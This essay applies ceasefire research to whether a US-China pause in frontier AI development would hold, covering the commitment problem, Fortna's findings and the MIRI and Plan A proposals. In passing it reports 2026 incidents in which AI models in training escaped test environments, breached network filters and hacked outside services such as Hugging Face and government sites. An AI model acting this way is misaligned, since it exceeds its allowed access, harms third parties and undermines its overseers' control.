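# Would a Negotiated Pause in Frontier AI Development Hold? Evidence from Research on Ceasefires

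## What a ceasefire is and what an AI pause would be

A ceasefire is an arrangement in which at least one party to a conflict commits to stop the violence, temporarily or permanently. A pause in frontier AI development would be an agreed halt to building more capable models, while people continue to use existing ones. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given date.

The main objection to an AI pause between the United States and China is that the other side will use it to get ahead. People have long raised the same objection to ceasefires. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moscow and Kyiv both want any ceasefire to be an enduring one, because each thinks the other could use a temporary break in the fighting to rearm and attack again. Political scientists have spent more than two decades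 studying which ceasefires last, and some of their findings may carry over to AI.

### Ceasefires, peace agreements and kinds of war

*Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025), a book of nine case studies by researchers and mediators, defines a ceasefire broadly enough to include both a spoken declaration by one side and a long written agreement among several. Some mediators use the word only for formal agreements with monitoring and a time limit.

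The book divides ceasefires in the broad sense into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is a temporary promise to stop fighting, with no provision for checking compliance. A preliminary ceasefire adds monitoring or verification, and often a timetable for talks. A definitive ceasefire sets the terms for ending the violence permanently, which in a civil war includes disarming at least one side or merging the armies.

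A peace agreement deals with the issues the war was fought over, such as territory or political power. A ceasefire normally does not settle those issues, though it can form part of a wider settlement. An AI pause would leave the United States and China competing over trade, technology and military strength, so it resembles a ceasefire more than a peace agreement. It would match the weakest class of ceasefire if both governments just publicly promised to stop training, and the preliminary class if they also agreed to inspections.

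Clayton and colleagues also distinguish ceasefires from partial measures, such as a promise to stop kidnapping politicians while the war goes on. Some AI proposals would be partial measures rather than pauses, such as a ban on one dangerous line of research while everything else continues.

Wars between states are the closer comparison for a deal between governments. After a civil war the parties have to live in one country, and the political scientist Barbara Walter argues that this makes such wars harder to resolve. Their ceasefires rarely leave the underlying quarrel untouched. States can each withdraw to their own territory and stay enemies. The United States and China would likewise keep their own governments, laboratories and data centres after any deal. (A pause among American companies alone would be a different matter, since one government could enforce it.)

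This comparison leaves few cases to study. Wars between states account for only 4 percent of the peace agreements from 1990 to 2018 in one database that Charap and colleagues cite, and most recent research is about civil wars. Much of the statistical evidence comes from Virginia Page Fortna of Columbia University, who studied 48 ceasefires in interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She urges caution because the sample is so small.

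### The commitment problem

Two sides can both want a deal and still fail to reach one because neither can trust the other to keep it once breaking it becomes advantageous. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. The table shows a simple version with invented payoffs for two rivals, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
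|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to an open race (2 each), but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If B keeps the deal, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by keeping the deal and 2 by cheating. The same is true for B, so both cheat and end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the AI companies, where many leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but none can risk slowing down alone.

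Cheating is less attractive if the other side can discover it in time. Suppose B discovers A's secret work with probability *q*, early enough to resume its own. A then gets 2 instead of 4, so A's expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 4 − 2*q*. This is less than the 3 that A gets for keeping the deal if *q* is more than one half. The required probability rises with the payoff from undetected cheating. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, *q* would have to exceed seven in eight. Anyone who believes that a short lead in AI could be decisive should therefore demand much better checks than someone who thinks a lead soon fades.

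Charap and colleagues describe two forms of the mistrust. One side may see the other as a determined aggressor waiting for a better chance of winning. Or it may think the other is sincere today but could change its mind, which is a reasonable worry about any country that holds elections or replaces its leaders. Accidents add to the mistrust, because after a war each side tends to read a stray shot as the start of an attack.

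### Measuring how long a deal lasts

Researchers don't agree on how to judge whether a ceasefire has succeeded. Some check whether battle deaths stay below a set number for a set period, and others check whether a peace agreement follows. Even a ceasefire that the parties violate can reduce violence in the longer run, so some scholars prefer to measure success by degree. Fortna measures durability, or how long peace lasts before war returns, and Charap and colleagues adopt that measure.

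Statistical studies of durability usually estimate the hazard, which is the chance that peace ends in the next period given that it has lasted until now. If 20 of 100 ceasefires collapse in the first year, the hazard for that year is 20 percent. If 8 of the remaining 80 collapse in the second year, the hazard for that year is 10 percent. The chance of surviving both years is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

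Working with hazards lets researchers include ceasefires that are still holding when the dataset closes, by counting the years each has lasted so far. It also gives a natural way to express the effect of a particular term in the agreement. If a ceasefire has a steady hazard of 10 percent a year, its chance of lasting five years is about 59 percent. If a term halves that hazard, the chance rises to about 77 percent.

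For an AI pause, months would be a better unit than years. Even a 3 percent chance of ending each month would leave a pause with only a 69 percent chance of lasting one year and a 48 percent chance of lasting two.

### What a pause would stop

AI developers need compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. They use it mainly for training and inference. A training run produces a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to serve users.

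Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text, takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion fragments of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A hundred thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 17 days.

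Training and inference can use the same chips, so a busy data centre is not in itself a sign of forbidden work. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, makes the two even harder to tell apart. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer has to run the model to produce those attempts, which is much the same computation as inference.

A pause would stop the largest training runs and the experiments that lead to better models, but chatbots and coding assistants would stay available. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company still had its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold in mid-August, while smaller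 training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

"Pacing", the word many in the industry prefer, can mean something much milder than a pause. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Beyond those thresholds, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff into inference, new applications or safety work. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The proposal's focus on automated research is also relevant to a pause, because existing models already do part of the research that leads to their successors. Negotiators who leave inference running would have to decide whether models may still be used for that research.

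### The position in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). IFP later put the number at more than 1,300. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI development deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. OpenAI has gone a little further in its policy plans, promising to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

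Diplomacy has moved more slowly. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel helps with accidents and misunderstandings, but it doesn't commit either country to stop training AI models.

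President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The two presidents also sounded quite different on international AI governance, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

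Before any commitment problem can arise, both sides must prefer mutual restraint to a race. The payoff table assumes that they do, but Trump's position casts doubt on this. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. He said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by a lot, and he promised to keep it that way. A government that thinks it is winning may prefer the race to a deal, and then better inspections will not persuade it to negotiate. Leaders do change their minds, and Trump agreed in the same week to share information on AI dangers with China.

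Meanwhile, one company paused on its own. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools, according to the company, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

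Training resumed on 1 October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported an 11-day halt, counted from the incident (*OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护*, 2026). Condon placed the decision to halt development just after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the full halt may have been shorter. OpenAI published its detailed account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. A rival relying only on that post would have learned of the resumption three weeks late.

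*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training and disclosed this afterwards. In ceasefire terms, these were unilateral cessations of hostilities, with no outside monitor and an end date that each company chose for itself. They are decent evidence that a leading developer can stop its biggest training runs at short notice and restart them. The companies did not make their pauses conditional on what a competitor did, so these episodes did not test the commitment problem.

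### How the two match

The ceasefire researchers studied wars. Applying their findings to AI is an inference, and it rests on three pairings.

| In a ceasefire | In an AI pause | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Training more capable models | Gunfire is loud and a training run is quiet |
| Ceasefire line | Capability threshold | A line has map coordinates, while a threshold depends on tests or on estimates of compute |
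| Rearming | Secret advance | A ceasefire need not forbid rearming, while a pause would forbid secret advance |

The third row matters most. Clayton and colleagues list rearming and regrouping among the hidden reasons parties enter ceasefires. An army that rearms during a ceasefire must still attack to benefit, and the attack is easy to see. Under an AI pause, the preparation that others fear is itself the forbidden act. A developer that secretly trains a better model gains its advantage the day the run succeeds, perhaps with no visible event to warn anyone.

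The incentives to stop differ as well. Warring parties often become willing to settle because fighting harms and endangers both sides. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from better models, and the damage from the incidents of 2026 fell partly on outsiders such as Hugging Face. Pressure for a pause would have to come largely from fear of what later models might do, and two governments can disagree about that for a long time.

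## The case that good terms would make a pause hold

In the Arab-Israeli war of 1948, one ceasefire failed within three months and the next lasted for years. Peace has often broken down between India and Pakistan but has held between North and South Korea, which remain hostile. Fortna starts from these contrasts in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and argues that the content of an agreement affects whether peace lasts. She finds that enemies who distrust each other can still write terms that keep them from going back to war. People who think an AI pause could hold argue similarly that the United States and China need terms that work without trust.

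### How terms can keep enemies at peace

According to Fortna, terms work by changing the incentive to attack, reducing each side's uncertainty about what the other intends, and preventing accidents or stopping them from spreading.

A guarantee from an outside power is one way to change incentives. Good Authority, a political science site, gives the case of Israel and Hamas, where promises from the United States and the Gulf states can reassure each side that it will be protected if the other attacks. In the game between A and B, the deal held only if the chance of discovery, *q*, was above one half. Suppose a guarantor takes away the 2 points that a discovered cheater would still get. Cheating is now worth 4(1 − *q*) + 0*q*, or 4 − 4*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds one quarter, so a credible punishment can make the deal hold even with weaker inspections.

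Military observers can reduce each side's uncertainty about what the other is doing. When an army drives trucks towards a ceasefire line, the other side has to guess whether it is preparing an assault or delivering food. United Nations observers have watched the line in Kashmir since 1949 so that India and Pakistan need not rely on guesses alone, though the observers did not prevent the war of 1965. A government's agreement to observers is also evidence of its intentions, because a government that plans a surprise attack has more to lose by letting them in.

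Enemies need a way to talk when accidents happen. Israel and Hamas had a channel through Qatar, and Good Authority explains that such channels let a party respond to an apparent breach without going back to war. Suppose two enemies face a 10 percent chance each month of an incident that looks like an attack, and half of such incidents lead to war. The risk of war is then 5 percent a month, and the ceasefire has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year. If a hotline cuts the share of incidents that lead to war from half to 10 percent, the monthly risk falls to 1 percent and the chance of lasting a year rises to 89 percent, even though neither side has become more trustworthy.

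### What Fortna found in 48 ceasefires

Fortna tested the theory on her 48 ceasefires between states. She defined an agreement's strength as the extent of its peacekeeping measures, which include demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees, joint commissions for settling disputes and a formal signed text.

She then estimated the hazard of renewed war, controlling for other factors that make peace easier or harder to keep. These include the cost of the war, the balance of military power, and how decisive the victory was, since a crushed army may be unable to fight again whatever the agreement requires. Her book *Peace Time* (2018), first published in 2004, also considers the two sides' earlier history of conflict.

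With these controls in place, stronger agreements were still associated with longer peace. According to the book, they "markedly lessen the risk of further war". This finding indicates the direction of the effect, but AI negotiators could not use it to forecast whether a pause would hold. Any precise figure from 48 cases would also be fragile. For example, if 6 of 24 ceasefires with strong terms failed, and 12 of the other 24 failed, the failure rates would be 25 and 50 percent. Three more failures in the first group and three fewer in the second would make the rates equal.

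Fortna also considered and rejected the rival explanation that strong terms merely reflect how likely peace already was. If she is right and the finding carries over to AI, two governments could make a pause more durable by improving its terms, without waiting for their relations to improve.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Two detailed proposals apply this kind of reasoning to AI, though they take their precedents more from arms control than from ceasefires. The stricter one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

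The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form the first Executive Council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would have to join, because a pause between the two leaders alone would last only until the next-best developers caught up, probably in a couple of years by the paper's estimate. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to follow once the United States and China agree, with access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining and sanctions for refusing.

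Members would ban training runs above a certain size and require approval for medium-sized ones. They would also ban research into better algorithms for general AI and research that could defeat the inspections. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for particular jobs, such as driving cars.

The research ban is the hardest part to win support for, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They defend it because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need 243 (3⁵) times less, so a job that takes 10,000 chips would take about 41. Inspectors who can find a large data center would be unable to search everywhere that 41 chips could be hidden. Sudden advances would be worse because they give no warning. The transformer, the design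 behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold on its own.

The draft assumes that each government will suspect the other of hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would not be enough. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using supply-chain data, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new chips as factories produced them. Owners of sizeable clusters would have to keep them in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check, at first in person, whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Inspectors could also interview researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. The American and Chinese governments would each do much of this checking themselves, so neither would have to rely on the word of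 the other or of an international agency.

Governments could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political support grew. The full agreement would have no fixed end date. Members might lift the limits once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, had many years of success and experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence. Before lifting them, members might also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. All this could take decades.

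Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. In November 2025 they also warned that the plan would get harder with time, and this has begun to happen. Once a model can do a large part of AI research, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more intrusive checks.

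### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a looser alternative called Plan A. The group makes forecasts, but it presents this scenario as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

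The deal in Plan A includes two pauses with a slow advance between them. The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes the first, a period of about six months in the scenario's 2029 when nobody does large-scale AI research. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as top human experts, the countries stop again and set vast numbers of these models to work on alignment. They go further only when they are confident they have solved it, so the second pause can continue indefinitely.

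Other countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, without a world regulator. The agreement would mainly prohibit the rapid feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Ordinary customers would keep their access to AI, which would keep improving for several years.

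In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls the deal "trustless", meaning it should be worth signing even if the other side tries as hard as it can to cheat. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies design or make them. They would then locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit.

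Some of these data centres would only run approved models for customers. The others would do research and training, and would publish nearly all their code and experiments but keep the finished models' parameters secret. Publication would help outsiders spot violations. It would also reduce the temptation to race, because a company gains little from a better algorithm that its competitors can copy at once. But secret projects could copy it too. The AI Futures Project guesses that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. It accepts this because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

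Fortna's three mechanisms all have counterparts in these proposals, although the matching below is an inference.

| What the terms do | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Make cheating pay less | Sanctions, then direct disruption of a forbidden project | Destruction of chips added since the deal, if it collapses |
| Reduce uncertainty | Independent American and Chinese checks on chips and researchers | Mutual audits and public research |
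| Contain accidents and disputes | A small council that can adjust the rules quickly | National regulators who can see and negotiate over each other's rules |

### Why Plan A's authors would not pause indefinitely

The AI Futures Project also describes an indefinite halt, Plan S, which closely resembles the MIRI draft. In a reply to a reader, the group called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group still recommends Plan A, largely because it does not expect any deal to last.

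*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is roughly 7 percent a year, which gives the deal a 71 percent chance of lasting five years and a 25 percent chance of lasting twenty. Alexander cites precedents from arms control. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

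Waiting also gives a secret project more time to catch up, and the same co-author puts the risk that one overtakes the parties to the deal at around 20 percent. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve, so a model that takes a city-sized data centre to train today may one day need only a university's computers. Alexander argues that it would then be impossible to make a deal that doesn't depend on trust.

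Plan A also argues that the length of a pause matters less than what researchers do with it. Safety work on weak models may not transfer to strong ones. Researchers who had spent a long pause studying AI before the transformer existed might have had to discard most of their results. But expert-level models could do an enormous amount of alignment research in a few years if people could keep them under control. A verified deal would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs and make up the difference with more chips, since no competitor could exploit the delay.

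The co-author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent under a crude ten-year slowdown that simply caps compute, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95 percent depends on the plan going well for a decade, which has about an even chance by the team's own estimate of how deals decay. The team is betting that a decade would be long enough, without promising that the pause would hold permanently. It wants new chips destroyed if the deal fails so that the race does not restart faster than before.

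Plan A relies on AI systems to do alignment research, an approach that Scher and colleagues had already criticised in general in 2025. They argued that early human-level models may be misaligned themselves, and that people would struggle to tell whether they could rely on the models' work. The MIRI researchers would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders could cut short if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. Someone who expects deals to decay quickly and thinks people can control expert-level AI should lean towards Plan A, but anyone who doubts that such AI would be safe to use has reason to prefer the MIRI draft, even at a high risk of collapse.

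### Halting first and negotiating afterwards

No government has agreed to either proposal. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined American legislation to slow frontier AI but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project replied on 1 December with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In it, Eli Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. He argues that Washington should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

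Lifland argues against relying on domestic measures because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei had suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The project's modelling suggests this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

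If the United States halted first, it would address the uncertainty about intentions in Fortna's theory. An insincere government can promise to slow down later as easily as a sincere one, but a country that stops its own research while ahead gives up progress it could have made. China would therefore learn something about American intentions from the halt, while the United States would learn about China's only from how Beijing responded. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

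The halt would put the negotiators under time pressure. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Kokotajlo is less worried, because he thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress and would slow too. But Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A's audited data centres is one to two years from being ready. A first agreement would probably have to be a plain halt on large-scale research. Governments could check it through compute declarations and physical inspections, without seeing each other's algorithms.

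## The case that a pause would be used to catch up

A plain halt is the quickest kind of pause to agree on, but sceptics trust it least. A country that had fallen behind could sign, prepare during the pause, and leave once it was ready. Armies have done this during ceasefires, and opponents of a pause expect governments and AI developers to do the same.

### Ceasefires used to regroup

Russia's recent wars offer several examples of a country using a ceasefire to catch up. *The Russian Way of Ceasefires, and the Traps It Sets for Europe* (Akimenko and Giles, 2026) argues that Moscow agrees to stop fighting when it is too weak to force the outcome it wants, and breaks the agreement when it feels strong enough to win.

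Their case is clearest in Chechnya, which had tried to secede from Russia. Chechen fighters retook the city of Grozny from the Russian army in 1996. An agreement signed at the end of August stopped the war and gave the two sides until the end of 2001 to settle their relations. But 37 months after the signing, Russian troops launched a full ground offensive, and Chechnya lost its de facto independence. Russian recovery was not the only cause. Chechen guerrillas had raided the neighbouring province of Dagestan that August, and Moscow blamed Chechens for apartment bombings that killed about 300 people. (Akimenko and Giles also report persistent allegations that Russia staged the bombings and encouraged the raid to create a pretext.)

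Russia gained from the wording of the August 2008 ceasefire in Georgia, which required Russian forces to withdraw but let Russian "peacekeeping forces" take additional security measures for the time being. Russia relabelled army units already in Georgia as peacekeepers, and soldiers painted peacekeeping badges on their vehicles. Those units then operated across and beyond the conflict zone without breaching the agreement's literal terms. In the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 left part of the border outside Kyiv's control, which made it easier for Russia to prepare the full-scale invasion of 2022.

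These cases show that a government can use a ceasefire this way and benefit from it, but not how often this happens. Akimenko and Giles chose them to illustrate Russian behaviour and did not count the ceasefires that Russia kept. US European Command funded the work, and China's record differs from Russia's. Akimenko and Giles also blame vague drafting and the lack of any penalty for much of what went wrong, which is partly an argument for better terms. They are more pessimistic about monitoring, and think Russia would probably compromise any monitoring system it was part of.

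In *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, written for the think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen reports that most ceasefires have minor failures within 10 days, and that larger failures tend to come between 65 and 193 days. If AI pauses failed on the same schedule, the first pause in Plan A, at about six months, would span most of the period when larger failures tend to occur.

Jensen attributes the figures only to "historical analysis", names no dataset, and defines neither kind of failure. He also doesn't give the share of ceasefires that ever suffer a large failure, so readers can't calculate a hazard rate from the range. The timings don't reveal motives either, since a ceasefire that collapses on day 65 may have failed because of an accident or because one side spent those days bringing up ammunition.

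CSIS expects Putin to use any ceasefire in Ukraine to rearm and reposition his forces. Charap and colleagues reported that Moscow suspects Kyiv of the same plan. Both could be right, since both armies can rearm during the same ceasefire. In that case, a side would gain an advantage only if it rebuilt faster than the other.

### Secret advance and lawful build-up

A country could gain from an AI pause through a secret advance, which is forbidden work on more capable models, such as a hidden training run. It could also gain through a lawful build-up, which is an increase in chips, power supply or staff that the agreement does not prohibit.

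Any pause that leaves existing models in use gives both countries an ordinary reason to keep building data centres. But the chips that serve customers during the pause could start training a new model the day it ended. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips finished a large training run in about 17 days. If a country with those chips added 300,000 similar ones during the pause, and could use them all equally well, it could repeat that run in a little over four days or do one four times as large in 17. Inspectors would have found no violation. The country could also have connected new power stations and hired engineers during the pause.

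This kind of preparation favours whichever side builds faster, which could be the leader. Suppose the leader starts with 300,000 chips and the follower with 100,000. If each adds 300,000, the leader's advantage falls from 3:1 to 1.5:1. If the leader adds 600,000 while the follower can get only 100,000, the advantage rises to 4.5:1.

So the answer depends largely on who can get chips. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He was talking about a race, but the point applies at least as strongly to a pause, when neither side may train better models and hardware is one of the few things either can still improve. Anthropic has also written that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, thanks partly to American export controls. If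 those controls stayed in place and worked, a hardware build-up permitted under the pause would probably favour the United States.

Better inspections could measure a lawful build-up but would not prevent it. To prevent it, negotiators would have to limit hardware, as Plan A does by putting new chips under joint control.

The agreement's wording would determine whether some ways of catching up were allowed. If it exempted safety research without defining it, a developer could describe capability experiments as safety tests, much as Russia described its soldiers as peacekeepers. Another example is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader's models would stay on sale during a pause, so a follower could keep training on their outputs unless the agreement or the seller prevented it.

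Whether a pause lets the trailing country catch up depends mostly on what the pause limits, and people use the word for two different limits. If the two countries agree that nobody may build a model more capable than today's best, the trailing country can lawfully keep training until it catches up. If they agree instead that neither may improve on its own best model, the gap stays the same.

### Why the leader is afraid to stop

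A leader's advantage consists of work that the follower has not yet done. While both are moving, the follower is chasing a target that keeps getting further away. If the leader stops alone, each month of the follower's work removes roughly a month of the gap. The follower may even move faster than the leader did over the same ground, because it can study the leader's papers and products. (Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects Chinese developers to slow down too.)

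*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei applied this reasoning in an essay in September. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that those projects could pull ahead. If the lead were six months and the follower kept up the leader's old pace, the follower would draw level after the leader had stopped for six months or worked at half speed for a year.

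Amodei fears a Chinese lead partly because he thinks Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are taking care to prevent. He also argues that even if those projects avoided harm, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that Amodei largely asserts this military claim without demonstrating it, because a drone war requires factories, minerals and trained units that a better model does not supply.

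Inspections would have to be stricter if Amodei is right than if Bauschard is, because the more a secret lead is worth, the higher the chance of getting caught must be to deter cheating.

Some Western critics object even to a slowdown that lets training continue. For example, Leavy (2026) wrote an UnHerd article titled *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### What Amodei would accept

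Amodei's statements about a pause can seem contradictory. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), his company said in June 2026 that a real pause would need major developers in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. In September, Amodei proposed something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

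In November he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

On 6 December Amodei returned to the subject on X. The Express Tribune (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*, reports that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone but was open to a global one that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added, "but we should try". He thought such a pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) adds that he thought a long pause was even less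 likely.

His positions are mostly consistent. If China verifiably stopped too, his first November reason would no longer apply, though the other two would still count against a long halt. He firmly rejects an American pause without China. He would support a joint pause, but he doubts that anyone can secure or maintain one, and he still doesn't advocate pausing in general.

He thinks it more realistic that democracies would regulate their own companies and constrain China through security and export measures, while China's leaders limited AI at home because it threatened the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) also lists limits on distillation among the measures he favours. Neither government would have to make a promise or trust the other to keep one. But this kind of slowdown would depend on Chinese leaders holding back while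 American policy restricted their chip supply, and they might conclude that holding back was too risky.

According to 杨, Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and is trying out a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor. These delays slightly reduce the lead over China, and they don't depend on anything China does.

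### Beijing's opposite suspicion

Chinese critics see the same proposals as a plan to keep China behind. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. If the United States did this well, he wrote, it would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, picked out that sentence, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated it in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

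China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington seeks "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan says the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The criticism is fair, but export controls on chips are American policy, and Amodei was asking the government to keep them and close the gaps.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by calling for cooperation with China while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suspected a commercial motive, since Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's. The Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, but readers can check Xiang's point against Amodei's own words. Similar criticism has appeared outside China, where The Decoder found "Cold War logic" in an earlier Amodei essay. Noahpinion's *23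 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both technology for verifying agreements and measures to extend the American lead over China. American readers may see that lead as insurance in case a deal fails, while readers in Beijing may think the purpose of the deal is to preserve the lead.

The Chinese fear is reasonable. If both countries stopped training better models for two years but the chip controls stayed, American companies could keep buying the best chips for inference, while Chinese companies would be limited to domestic chips and whatever the controls let through. When training resumed, the United States would have a larger hardware advantage than before. A ban on research into better algorithms, like the one in the MIRI draft, would make this worse for China, because developers with few chips use better algorithms to make up for the shortage.

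China's doubts about a pause predate the September essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responded in June to Anthropic's earlier proposal, with an argument unrelated to chip controls. Like Americans, the Fudan researchers worry about secret advances. They write that companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing to improve their models internally, and that research by states is hard to monitor. In May, eight American technology firms had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which the researchers took as a sign that leading work was moving out of sight.

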